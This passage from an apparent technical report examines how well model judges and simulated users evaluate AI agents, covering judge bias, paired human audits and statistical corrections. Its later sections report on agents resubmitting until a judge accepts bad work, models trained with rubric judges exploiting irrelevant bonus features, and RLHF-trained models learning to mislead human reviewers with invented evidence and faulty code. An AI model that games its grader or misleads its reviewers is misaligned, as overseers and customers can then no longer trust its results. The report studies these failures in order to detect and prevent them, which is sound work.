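Li counted a version as clearly better if the 95% interval for its improvement excluded zero. The test results were inconclusive for 33 of the 60 comparisons, and the judges' verdicts showed a clear improvement in eight of those. For example, a change to Claude Sonnet 4.5's settings and the software around it lowered its success rate on the tests by 0.4 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimated change was +8.0 points with GPT-5 mini as the judge and +9.6 with GPT-6 Sol, and both intervals excluded zero.

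The judges were too confident in these eight cases, but the upgrades were not necessarily bad. In six of them the new version also did slightly better on the tests, and the improvement may be real. The judges also missed three improvements that the tests had established, for a total of 11 wrong or unsupported decisions out of 60. A simulated judge that treated all versions alike disagreed with the tests even more often, in about a third of comparisons. The real judges probably did better because their errors favored newer versions, and many of those versions were better. This bias would not help a team whose new version is no better than the old one.

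Sometimes a judge picks the wrong agent because it applies a different standard. Li also had judges grade older τ-bench conversations. In the retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was 9 points higher than GPT-4o's according to the final database state, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. The shop's policy forbids agents from using a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this about seven times per successful conversation, while GPT-4o did it about once in every two successful conversations. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule nearly a third of the time when it rejected Claude's successful conversations, and never when it rejected GPT-4o's.

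GPT-6 Sol was arguably right that Claude had broken the policy. But a customer like Dana Okafor, who wants her refund, would hardly care whether the agent wrote its message before or after calling its tool. More calibration cannot settle which standard should apply, so the customer or the company has to choose one before anybody measures how often the judge is wrong.

### Does the agent's closing message mislead the judge?

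A coding agent usually ends with a message explaining what it did. A confident message might persuade a judge to pass a bad patch, and strong agents might write more convincing messages. Li tested this on 21 agents and 100 problems. Each judge graded the same patch alone, with the agent's closing message, and with a message the agent had written about a different problem.

Adding the agent's own message changed the false acceptance rate by −1.5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. None of these changes was distinguishable from zero, and the data fit poorly with an average increase of more than about 3.5 points. Because only the message changed, this experiment can support a causal conclusion, unlike the association with capability. It covers only short closing messages about code, so a judge that reads a whole conversation may still be persuaded.

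### Close pairs of agents

A model judge can rank agents well when they differ a lot. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested a simulated user and a model judge together on 25 agents, from small open models to leading commercial ones, using retail and airline tasks from τ²-bench. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, ranked the agents in nearly the same order as the benchmark's own score, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the same order.

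The researchers then compared the agents in pairs. When two agents' benchmark scores were at least 10 points apart, the judge ranked the worse one higher in only 0.9% of pairs. When the scores were closer, it did so in 31%, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Successive versions of one product are often within 10 points of each other, so the correlation of 0.94 has little bearing on most release decisions.

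The 31% rate may overstate the judge's errors. Each agent's benchmark score is uncertain by several points, so the benchmark may rank some close pairs in the wrong order. The 95% interval for the rate is also wide, from 12% to 50%, because the calculation includes only 13 underlying models.

The average of four judges' scores misranked exactly as many close pairs as the best single judge, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Bodhwani and colleagues reduced the error rate to 14.8% by refusing to rank two agents when the gap in the judge's scores was small enough to be noise. This left more than half of the close pairs unranked, which are the cases where a human verdict is most useful.

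### Correcting many verdicts with a few

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a small number of human verdicts with a large number of model verdicts. It does not require the judge to have the same error rates for both agents. The human verdicts provide the basic estimate, and the judge's verdicts adjust it for the luck of which tasks the customer happened to check:

estimated improvement = C + λ(M_rest − M_checked).

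C is the new agent's improvement over the old one according to the customer, on the tasks the customer checked. M_checked is the improvement according to the model judge on those tasks, and M_rest is the same measure on all the other tasks. The weight λ determines how much the judge's verdicts count.

Suppose two agents attempt 300 tasks and the customer checks both results on 40 of them. The new agent succeeds on six tasks where the old one failed and fails on five where the old one succeeded, so C is 1/40, or 2.5 points. The judge's verdicts show an improvement of 10 points on the same 40 tasks and 8 points on the other 260. With λ = 1, the estimate is 2.5 + (8 − 10) = 0.5 points. With λ = 0.2, it is 2.1 points. The judge's verdicts seem biased toward the new agent, but this bias is in both M_rest and M_checked, so it cancels out on average if the 40 tasks are drawn at random.

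The paper that introduced the adjustable weight, *PPI++* (2023), explains how to choose λ from the data. With λ = 0, the estimate ignores the judge. With the best possible weight and a large number of judged tasks, the method multiplies the effective number of human verdicts by

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the customer's. If ρ is 0.9, each human verdict is worth about five. If ρ is 0.5, it is worth 1.33, and if ρ is 0.2, only 1.04. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, express the same result as a saving: the judge replaces a share of about ρ² of the human verdicts.

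When two agents are compared, ρ is the correlation across tasks between two differences. Each is the new agent's result minus the old agent's, one according to the customer and the other according to the judge. This correlation is usually lower than the one for a single agent's results. In Li's data, the median was 0.21 for differences and 0.31 for single agents. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, and those tasks can't be used to tell which version is better. The judge can help only by being right about the few tasks on which the versions differ.

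With few human verdicts, using the judge can make the estimate worse. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the guarantee in *PPI++*, an estimate at least as good as one from human verdicts alone, holds only for large samples. The method has to estimate λ from the same few verdicts, and a poor estimate of λ adds noise. For normally distributed data, the judge helps only if ρ is greater than 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of tasks the customer has checked. With 20 tasks, this threshold is about 0.24, so a judge with Li's median correlation of 0.21 would make the estimate worse. Differences between pass-or-fail verdicts are not normally distributed, so the threshold is only a rough guide here.

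### A paired audit

In a paired audit, the customer checks both agents' work on a random sample of tasks. Li recommends this before important release decisions. It could go as follows:

1. The customer and the team agree on what counts as success, including which broken rules make a result unacceptable.
2. The team runs the current versions of both agents on the same tasks, and the judge grades all the results.
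3. A program draws some of the tasks at random.
4. The customer checks both results for each of these tasks, without knowing which agent produced which or what the judge decided.
5. The team calculates the estimated improvement and its 95% interval, and adds the judge's verdicts if the sample is large enough for them to help.

Testing both agents on the same tasks reduces the number of human verdicts needed. In Li's version pairs, the median correlation between the two agents' test results was about 0.6. At that correlation, a paired comparison needs roughly 60% fewer human verdicts than one that gives each agent its own random tasks. Gao and colleagues found that pairing was generally better in the six collections of machine translations they examined, though they show that in theory it isn't always.

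The results have to be current because old ones don't show how the judge handles the new agent. Some teams keep a fixed set of human-graded results and have the judge regrade it periodically. This detects changes in the judge, such as an update by its provider, but changes in the agent don't affect the judge's errors on the fixed set.

Random selection matters because a customer who looks only at suspicious or impressive results gets a distorted picture. A more sophisticated plan is to check a larger share of the tasks where the judge's verdicts for the two agents differ, and correct for this in the calculation. In Li's simulations, this gave slightly wider intervals than a simple random sample combined with the judge's verdicts.

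Li simulated such audits by drawing 80 of the tasks at random and using the test results in place of a customer's verdicts. The table shows the average width of the 95% interval for the improvement.

| Method | Interval width |
|---|---|
| Reference verdicts only | 14.9 points |
| With the judge at full weight (λ = 1) | 19.8 points |
| With the judge at a tuned weight (*PPI++*) | 14.2 points |

The judge therefore narrowed the interval by only 5%, about as much as a handful of extra tasks would. At full weight, it made the interval about a third wider. The tuned judge helped more on a set of web tasks with expert verdicts, where it narrowed the interval by 13%. All these judges read the agent's work without running it, and the verdicts of a judge that tried out the product might correlate better with the customer's.

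Intervals based on the judge alone looked precise but contained the true difference only 80% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. The audit intervals contained it about 94% of the time. With only 20 tasks, that figure fell to just under 90% for the tuned method, so Li suggests planning for at least 40.

### Where a customer's hours help most

The number of tasks the customer has to check depends mostly on how small a difference the team wants to detect. Without a judge, a standard approximation is

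n ≈ 7.85 × (d − D²) / D²,

where D is the true difference in success rates and d is the share of tasks on which the two agents' outcomes differ. This gives the team an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If outcomes differ on 25% of tasks, detecting a 15-point improvement takes about 80 tasks, but detecting a 5-point improvement takes about 780. A judge with a correlation of 0.46, much higher than the median for Li's coding agents, would reduce the 780 to about 610.

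Reviewers in the Remote Labor Index study took about 11 minutes per result. At that pace, a customer would need about 30 hours to check both results for 80 tasks, and almost 300 hours for 780 tasks. Few customers have that much time, so the team often won't know whether a small improvement is real. It can then choose the cheaper version or keep the old one, and save the customer's time for testing a bigger change.

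The judge is still useful for deciding what the customer should look at. According to *GAUGE*, it can reliably rule out versions that are much worse. That can leave one or two serious candidates for an audit. A new audit makes sense when the team changes the judge or the simulated user, or when the candidates are close. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend using such triggers for audits rather than a fixed schedule.

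The customer should also check the outcome instead of rating the conversation. Satisfaction did not predict success when Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate 150 conversations. The agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations they found satisfying and in 57.3% of all 150. The earlier τ-bench study with human customers had a similar result.

An hour spent on step 1 may help more than an hour of checking, because a mistake about what counts as success affects every verdict. GPT-6 Sol graded hundreds of τ-bench conversations by a standard that the benchmark's score ignores, and grading more would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. Customers often work out what they want by looking at results, so it makes sense for them to check a few before settling the criteria. The team should then leave those tasks out of the random sample, because the customer used them to set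 the criteria.

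## What happens when agents are optimised against a model proxy

When a team compares two finished agents, the judge's mistakes distort the result but don't change the agents. If an agent can try again after each rejection, or if its developer trains it on the judge's scores, its work starts to adapt to the judge. Both processes select for work the judge accepts, including bad work that it wrongly rates as good.

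### Resubmitting until the judge accepts

This can happen without any training. Suppose an agent cannot do a certain task, and the judge wrongly passes 10% of bad attempts. If the judge's verdicts on different attempts are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of n attempts is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

With ten attempts, this is 65%. The agent is no better at the task, and each verdict is as accurate as the developer measured.

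Verdicts on the same task are usually correlated, which lowers the figure. In the extreme case, the judge accepts every bad attempt on 10% of tasks and none on the rest, so retrying achieves nothing. The middle column of the table assumes that the judge's leniency varies across tasks according to a beta distribution, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two verdicts on the same task.

| Attempts | Independent verdicts | Correlation of 0.5 | Fully correlated verdicts |
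|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 37% | 10% |

Im's judge nearly always gave the same verdict when it graded an episode twice, so an agent would gain little by resubmitting identical work to such a judge. But agents usually change whatever the judge objected to before they resubmit, and that may not be what is wrong with the work. The table assumes that the agent ignores the judge's objections, so it may understate the risk.

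Retrying is harder when the reviewer is human. At the pace of the reviewers in the Remote Labor Index study, ten attempts would take almost two hours to review, and most people would ask why the work keeps coming back long before the tenth. A model judge can review ten attempts in minutes, and if it starts each review with an empty context, it has no record of earlier rejections. Some people would tire and accept the tenth attempt just to be rid of it, but they would seldom have to review 50.

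Most agents can do some of their tasks, so retries also bring in good work. Consider 100 tasks that an agent gets right 60% of the time and another 100 that it can never do, with a judge that passes 90% of good work and 10% of bad. After one attempt at each task, the judge accepts 68 results, of which 54 are good. If the agent can try each task up to ten times until the judge accepts a result, and the verdicts are independent, the judge accepts 165, of which 93 are good. The retries add 39 good results and 58 bad ones, because the tasks still open after a few rounds are mostly those the agent cannot do.

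In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied agents that kept writing programs until one passed an incomplete set of tests. Extra attempts cannot lower the tests' false acceptance rate, so accuracy has a ceiling that more computing power cannot raise. Once they counted the harm done by wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten. A developer who allows retries should therefore measure false acceptance over the whole loop, because the rate for a single verdict can greatly understate the risk.

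The judge's scores can also diverge from people's when an agent revises its work in response to feedback. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one language model edited essays and another scored them and suggested improvements. The judge's scores for the original essays were close to those of human readers, but it scored the edited essays much higher than people did. This gap was larger when the judge and the editing model were given the same conversation history, which is a reason to give the judge its own context, as Anthropic's grader has. The gap was smaller with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. Both models are old, so its size may be different with current models.

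### Overfitting to one simulated user

Reinforcement learning changes the agent itself. If one simulated user plays the customer throughout, the agent learns how to deal with that particular customer.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *LOGIGEN* by training a customer-service agent twice. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer both times, but with a different temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. The simulated customer was highly predictable at 0.1, and its replies varied more at 1.0.

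The agent with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and learned faster. The researchers then tested both agents with GPT-4.1 as the customer. On retail tasks, the score of the agent with the predictable customer peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The other agent's score held steady or kept improving, and eventually overtook it. The first agent showed no decline when tested with DeepSeek-V3.2, which had also played the customer in training, so a developer who tested it only with that model would have missed the problem.

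The reward depended on the state of a database, as in τ-bench, so the agent got no reward for pleasing the customer. Zeng and colleagues think the agent instead learned phrasings that got extra hints or favorable replies from one particular model. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment measured scores and cannot confirm it.

Zeng and colleagues trained their main agent with the more varied customer. It succeeded on 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks, compared with 40.7% for the model they started from. But DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the customer in that test too, so the agent might do worse with an unfamiliar one.

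Simulated users can vary in more than the randomness of their wording. Suh and colleagues trained general-purpose assistants with different simulated users and then swapped the users. One simulated user was a language model told to play a user, and another was a model trained on real people's messages. Model judges scored the conversations from 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-playing user | Trained with the user based on real messages |
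|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Based on real messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Based on other real messages, absent from training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with the role-playing user. With either of the other users, the assistant that trained with the role-playing user falls about ten points behind. Suh and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of situations an assistant encounters when it trains with a predictable role-playing user.

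Phan and colleagues, who built the MIMESIS simulated user, found a similar but smaller advantage for agents. They trained one agent with MIMESIS-9B as the user and another with GPT-5.5, then tested both with nine simulated users that neither had trained with. The MIMESIS-trained agent scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1 across eight sets of tasks. Its average rose to 31.1 when a coaching model also turned the simulated user's private thoughts into notes on what the agent could have done better. Those thoughts are one model's guess at what a customer would think. All nine test users were also simulated, so the gains may not carry over to people.

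### Practicing on customers who leave things out

If real customers say less than simulated ones, it seems sensible to train agents with simulated customers who say less. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Not Every User Says It All*. The simulated customer wrote its reply as usual, but before the agent saw it, a program replaced randomly chosen sentences with a note that they were inaudible. This kept the customer's goals and knowledge the same, whereas a prompt to be vague might have changed them.

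The table shows success rates for their larger agent on τ²-bench's retail tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks for hotels, restaurants, trains and attractions.

| Agent's training | τ²-bench, full replies | τ²-bench, 40% hidden | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, 40% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| With full replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
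| With 40% of sentences hidden | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training the agent on incomplete replies did not make it better at handling them. Neither mixing full and incomplete replies nor gradually hiding more information during training helped by more than the normal variation between runs. Telling the agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask for missing information five times as often, but its success rate hardly changed.

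Ordinary training gives every turn of a conversation the same credit, so in a successful conversation a pointless repeated search gets as much credit as a useful question about a missing date. Bao and colleagues had the agent write down, before each action, what the task required, what was still missing and how it was trying to fill the gap. Their training method then compared turns from different attempts at the same task in which these notes described the same situation. With 40% of sentences hidden, the larger agent's success rate on ToolWOZ was 81.5%, compared with 74.8% after ordinary training on the same incomplete replies. On τ²-bench, the improvement was smaller, from 39.2% to 42.7%.

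The agent in the new method also had a head start from brief training on 33 of its own conversations. This probably doesn't explain the gain, because another method with the same head start reached only 59.1% on ToolWOZ. A more important limitation is that the simulated customer always had the missing information and could repeat it, which an undecided person cannot do.

### When people use the trained agents

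Very few researchers have trained an agent on simulated users and then tested it with real people. The results so far are mixed, and the gains are moderate.

Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. At each turn, participants chose the better response, and the conversation continued from that response. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance, even though its scores from model judges had risen by 20 points in simulation. The assistant trained with the user based on real messages won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the assistant trained with the role-playing user. Participants often found this assistant more natural and more attentive to context, though some thought it wrote too much.

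Better role-playing might narrow this gap. Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant with a role-playing user that was given personas. On WildBench, which tests assistants on real people's requests and uses model judges, this assistant beat the untrained one 61.3% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the assistant trained with the plain role-playing user and 68.4% for the one trained with the user based on real messages. Using a larger role-playing model brought no clear gain.

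An earlier experiment had better results with a role-playing user. *CollabLLM* (2025) trained an assistant to take into account how its response would affect the rest of the conversation. During training, a simulated user continued the conversation for a few turns, and the reward depended on how well those turns went. In a study with 201 people who wrote similar kinds of documents, 56.9% of those who used the trained assistant gave their document one of the highest ratings, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original model. They also finished about 10% faster. Some complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

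These two studies do not necessarily contradict each other. The reward in *CollabLLM* combined measures of the finished work with measures of efficiency and engagement, while Suh and colleagues used only a judge's overall score for the conversation. The studies also differed in their starting models and in how they collected people's opinions. An unrealistic simulated user can apparently be useful if the reward measures something the customer cares about. But the scores in simulation did not reliably indicate the size of the benefit. On document editing, a model judge's rating of the trained assistant's interactivity doubled, from 46 to 92 out of 100, whereas the share of people who found the assistant highly engaging rose from 42.6% to 63.8%.

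*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that developers improved a customer-service agent for managing payment cards by repeatedly testing it on simulated customers. In a live trial, its self-service rate was 4.9 percentage points higher than that of an agent for card deliveries. Its net promoter score, which measures how willing customers are to recommend a service, was 36.69 points higher. The two agents did different jobs, so the trial cannot show how much of the difference came from testing on simulated customers.

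These studies show that practice with simulated users can make an assistant more pleasant and efficient to work with over an hour or less. None of them looked at people who kept coming back with a long project for weeks.

### Why training finds the judge's bias

A model judge's score can be divided into three parts, as Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do:

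score = true quality + bias + noise.

A judge is biased if it consistently scores work higher or lower for features unrelated to quality, such as a confident tone. Noise is the part of the score that would change if the judge graded the same work again.

Training reinforces attempts with high scores, and a high score can come from quality, bias or noise. If the three are independent and normally distributed, each one's share of a high score is proportional to its variance between attempts. Suppose the variances of quality, bias and noise are 4, 1 and 1. An attempt that scores six points above average will then, on average, owe four of those points to quality, one to bias and one to noise. The noise doesn't carry over to the next attempt, but the agent can repeat the habits behind the other five points.

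As training continues, the agent gets close to the best work it can do, and its attempts differ less in quality. If the variance of quality falls to 0.5 and the other variances stay the same, then for an attempt that scores six points above average, only 1.2 of those points come from quality and 2.4 come from bias. The judge has not changed, but most of the lasting improvement in its scores now comes from its bias. Quality can also fall, because raising the judge's score may take up space or effort that useful content needs.

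Researchers measured this pattern before model judges with rubrics became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model, a model that outputs a score, in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and optimized a language model against those. The large model's scores rose at first, then peaked and fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. When the researchers simply picked the highest-scoring of many attempts, the large model's score followed the formula

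improvement = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The improvement is greatest at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. A better reward model moves the peak further out. The formula describes an experiment in which another model supplied the "true" quality, so it doesn't tell a developer where the peak would be for a real customer.

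### Rubrics that stop working

A rubric breaks quality into specific criteria, which might make it harder to game than a single overall score. Wang and colleagues tested this by building a judge with a known bias. One model graded each response against the rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a certain irrelevant feature. The four features were particular words, blessings, praise of the response itself and a fixed format. For each feature, they trained a small Qwen model on two sets of tasks, one on following instructions and one on health questions.

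In six of the eight cases, the model learned to exploit the bonus. Its total score kept rising while its rubric score leveled off or fell. After training on health questions with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 36.1 on a separate health test, compared with 42.8 before any training and 47.4 after training without a bonus.

The time it took to find the bonus varied enormously. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in good and bad responses during the first 60 training steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses.

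| Tasks | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

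A feature that often accompanies good work spreads sooner, probably because training reinforces both. Developers are least likely to notice biases towards such features, because early in training the features look like signs of quality.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for reward hacking in training records. It has access to the tasks, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early responses with later ones, proposes a shortcut, counts how often that shortcut appears and narrows down when it began. The better of two versions found the problem in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting point were off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six. Self-praise, for example, may look harmless in a single response but is suspicious if nearly every response has started to include it.

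Wang and colleagues planted one obvious bias at a time, so real cases will be harder to detect. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did not plant any biases. They trained Qwen models on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o mini as an inexpensive judge. Every 20 steps, they also had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade responses to a separate set of questions. It cost 20 times as much, which was too expensive for grading every attempt.

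On the medical questions, both judges' scores rose together for about 240 steps. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the maximum length.

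Almost all the disagreement came from the training judge accepting too much. Late in training, on around 40% of the medical criteria, it passed answers from the largest model that the stronger judge failed. It never wrongly rejected answers on more than 3.1% of criteria. A judge's false acceptance rate on ordinary work is therefore a poor guide to its rate on work from an agent trained against it.

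The stronger judge is also a model and has its own biases. A constant difference in strictness would not make one score fall as the other rises, so the divergence is good evidence of reward hacking. But both judges may miss the same flaws.

### Changing the rubric at every step

Rubric dropout randomly removes some criteria from each rubric at every training step. The training procedure scores the attempts it compares on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison is fair. A trick that satisfies only one criterion earns a reward only some of the time, while an answer that is good in many ways still scores well.

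The table shows the results for the largest model when the researchers removed about half the criteria. The figures are averages over steps 400 to 600, in percentage points.

| Questions | Gap between judges, full rubric | Gap with dropout | Stronger judge's score, full rubric | Score with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 40.3 | 38.4 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Science | 37.2 | 29.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

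Dropout closed about 5% of the gap on medical questions and 21% on science questions. Some of the gap did not come from training, since the judges already differed by 29 points early in the medical run. Even so, most of the growth in the gap remained. For the smallest model, dropping half the medical criteria slightly widened the gap.

Dropout also did little to raise models' peak scores. On the science questions, the model with the full rubric peaked at 67.5, while the dropout model averaged 57.4 late in training. Stopping near the peak would have helped more than dropout did, but finding the peak requires regular checks by an evaluator other than the training judge. A small sample of human verdicts would work, provided the developer doesn't train on them.

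Rubrics often state the same requirement several times. If three criteria all ask for a clear structure and the training procedure independently drops each with a probability of 50%, all three are absent only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and dropping each group together. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between attempts left the model slightly worse than training with the ordinary rubric, possibly because those are the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

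### Predicting which weakness comes first

A developer can test a judge for weaknesses before training, but may find more than there is time to fix. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked which of them an agent will discover first. They studied judges that compare answers to math problems with a reference solution and sometimes accept responses with no real answer in them. Their prediction uses a quantity called exposure:

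exposure = attempts per step × share of attempts with the pattern × judge's false acceptance rate for it.

Exposure is the expected number of times per training step that the judge accepts a given kind of bad answer from the agent. Suppose the judge accepts one kind of empty answer 90% of the time, but the agent produces it in only 0.2% of attempts. With 256 attempts per step, the exposure is about 0.5. If the judge accepts another kind only 40% of the time, but the agent produces it in 3% of attempts, the exposure is about 3.1. The agent will probably exploit the second kind first, although the first would look more serious if we tested only the judge.

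The agent exploited a weakness in the proxy in 12 of the 36 main training runs. In all 12, it first exploited the weakness with the highest exposure, which was also the one with the highest false acceptance rate in only six. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one weakness with a fixed rule, as a developer might, and in three of them correctly predicted which weakness the agent would exploit first.

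Exploitation happened only on hard problems. The training method compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces each according to how far its reward is from the group average. If only one attempt earns a reward, it is 2.5 standard deviations above the average, compared with 0.5 for each rewarded attempt when six succeed. A trick therefore gains the agent little on a problem it can solve, but may be the only way to earn a reward on one it can't. This means training is most likely to teach the agent to deceive the reviewer on the tasks where a customer most needs a reliable one.

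A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not protect it from being exploited, because that accuracy does not measure how the judge handles unusual answers. One judge told right answers from wrong ones with 97.9% accuracy and another with 93.3%. On the hard problems, training exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one.

These were small models, and Lyu and colleagues had taught them to give the empty answers beforehand. Without this preparation, such answers were so rare that no exploitation occurred within 300 training steps. The method also predicts only the first weakness to be exploited. In several runs, a different one took over later, usually one that the judge accepted more often. A developer who fixes the first weakness therefore needs to measure exposure again.

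### Training that fools people

Human judges, like model proxies, are open to exploitation. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models to win human approval on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. People then had between three and ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After the training, they approved more answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

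Without being told to mislead anyone, the models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try.

The reward during training came from automatic substitutes for human approval, because people could not have graded so many attempts. This makes the result more worrying for anyone who plans to train against a model judge and have a person check the finished agent. The same outputs may mislead both the person and the judge, particularly if the judge was trained on human ratings.

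In practice, an agent can make many more attempts against a model judge than against a human reviewer. Each of Lyu and colleagues' training runs used 76,800 attempts. A person grading one a minute would need 1,280 hours and would probably notice long before the end that the answers had become strange. A model judge with fixed instructions and no memory applies the same standard to every attempt, which gives training a stable target. No study has trained one agent directly on people and another on a model judge for the same number of attempts, so it is unknown which reviewer would become unreliable sooner.

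The reviewers in Wen and colleagues' study had only a few minutes. A customer might do better with more time and with evidence that the agent did not write, such as a credit card statement showing whether a refund has arrived.
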